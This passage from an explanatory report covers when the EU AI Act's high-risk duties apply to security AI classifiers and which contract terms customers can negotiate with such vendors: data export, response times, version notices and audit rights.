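None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

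Many SOC classifiers will remain outside these rules even then. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a system that monitors water pressure. But under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, and a similar exception covers biometric systems used solely for that purpose. A model that looks for malware or suspicious logins would therefore usually not be high-risk, even if it protects a power company.

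Whether a tool is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on who uses it. If a company also used its login monitoring to evaluate employees' behaviour, the tool could be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses covers monitoring and evaluating workers. Facial recognition like Rite Aid's would probably be high-risk wherever EU law allowed it. A gun detector's status is less certain, because it looks for objects rather than identifying people.

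### Contract terms that carry feedback

Where the law requires no feedback, customers have to negotiate it. A contract could include terms such as these, with deadlines that suit the system:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Data rights | The customer can export its alerts, scores and verdicts. The vendor may train on them only for agreed purposes, and records which models used them. |
| Response times | The vendor acknowledges a reported missed attack within one working day and offers a workaround within three. It answers reports of false alarms within two weeks. |
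| Version notices | The vendor announces changes to the model, its instructions or its threshold two weeks in advance. The customer can return to the old version for a month. |
| Audit access | The customer can inspect a random sample of closed alerts, plant test attacks, and share the results with an independent reviewer. |

Data rights also need to cover the end of the contract. A customer that cannot export its verdicts will have to start again with its next vendor. The vendor also needs to know which models it trained on whose data, because it may have to delete those models as well as the original files. Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its images and tell third parties to delete the images they had received.

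A strict deadline for fixing every false alarm could do harm, because the quickest fix is often a broad exception. It is safer to require a prompt answer and a temporary workaround, and allow time to test a permanent change. The vendor should have to reply even if it decides to change nothing, so the customer can add its own exception.

Vendors have good reasons to limit audits. Detailed results could help attackers, and a planted attack could disrupt other customers on a shared system. A separate test environment would reduce both risks, but it would have to run the same version as the live service, with the same settings. The customer would still need to examine alerts the classifier closes in the live service, because test cases cannot show how it handles activity from the customer's own backups and administrators.

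A small company may be unable to change a vendor's standard contract. Schools, hospitals or local authorities that use the same product could negotiate together, which would also let them compare errors. Even without new terms, a buyer can ask before signing how to report a missed attack and who will respond.

The customer should also accept obligations. It could promise to record an outcome for every alert in a small random sample, give its reasons for exceptions, and name someone to receive the vendor's warnings.
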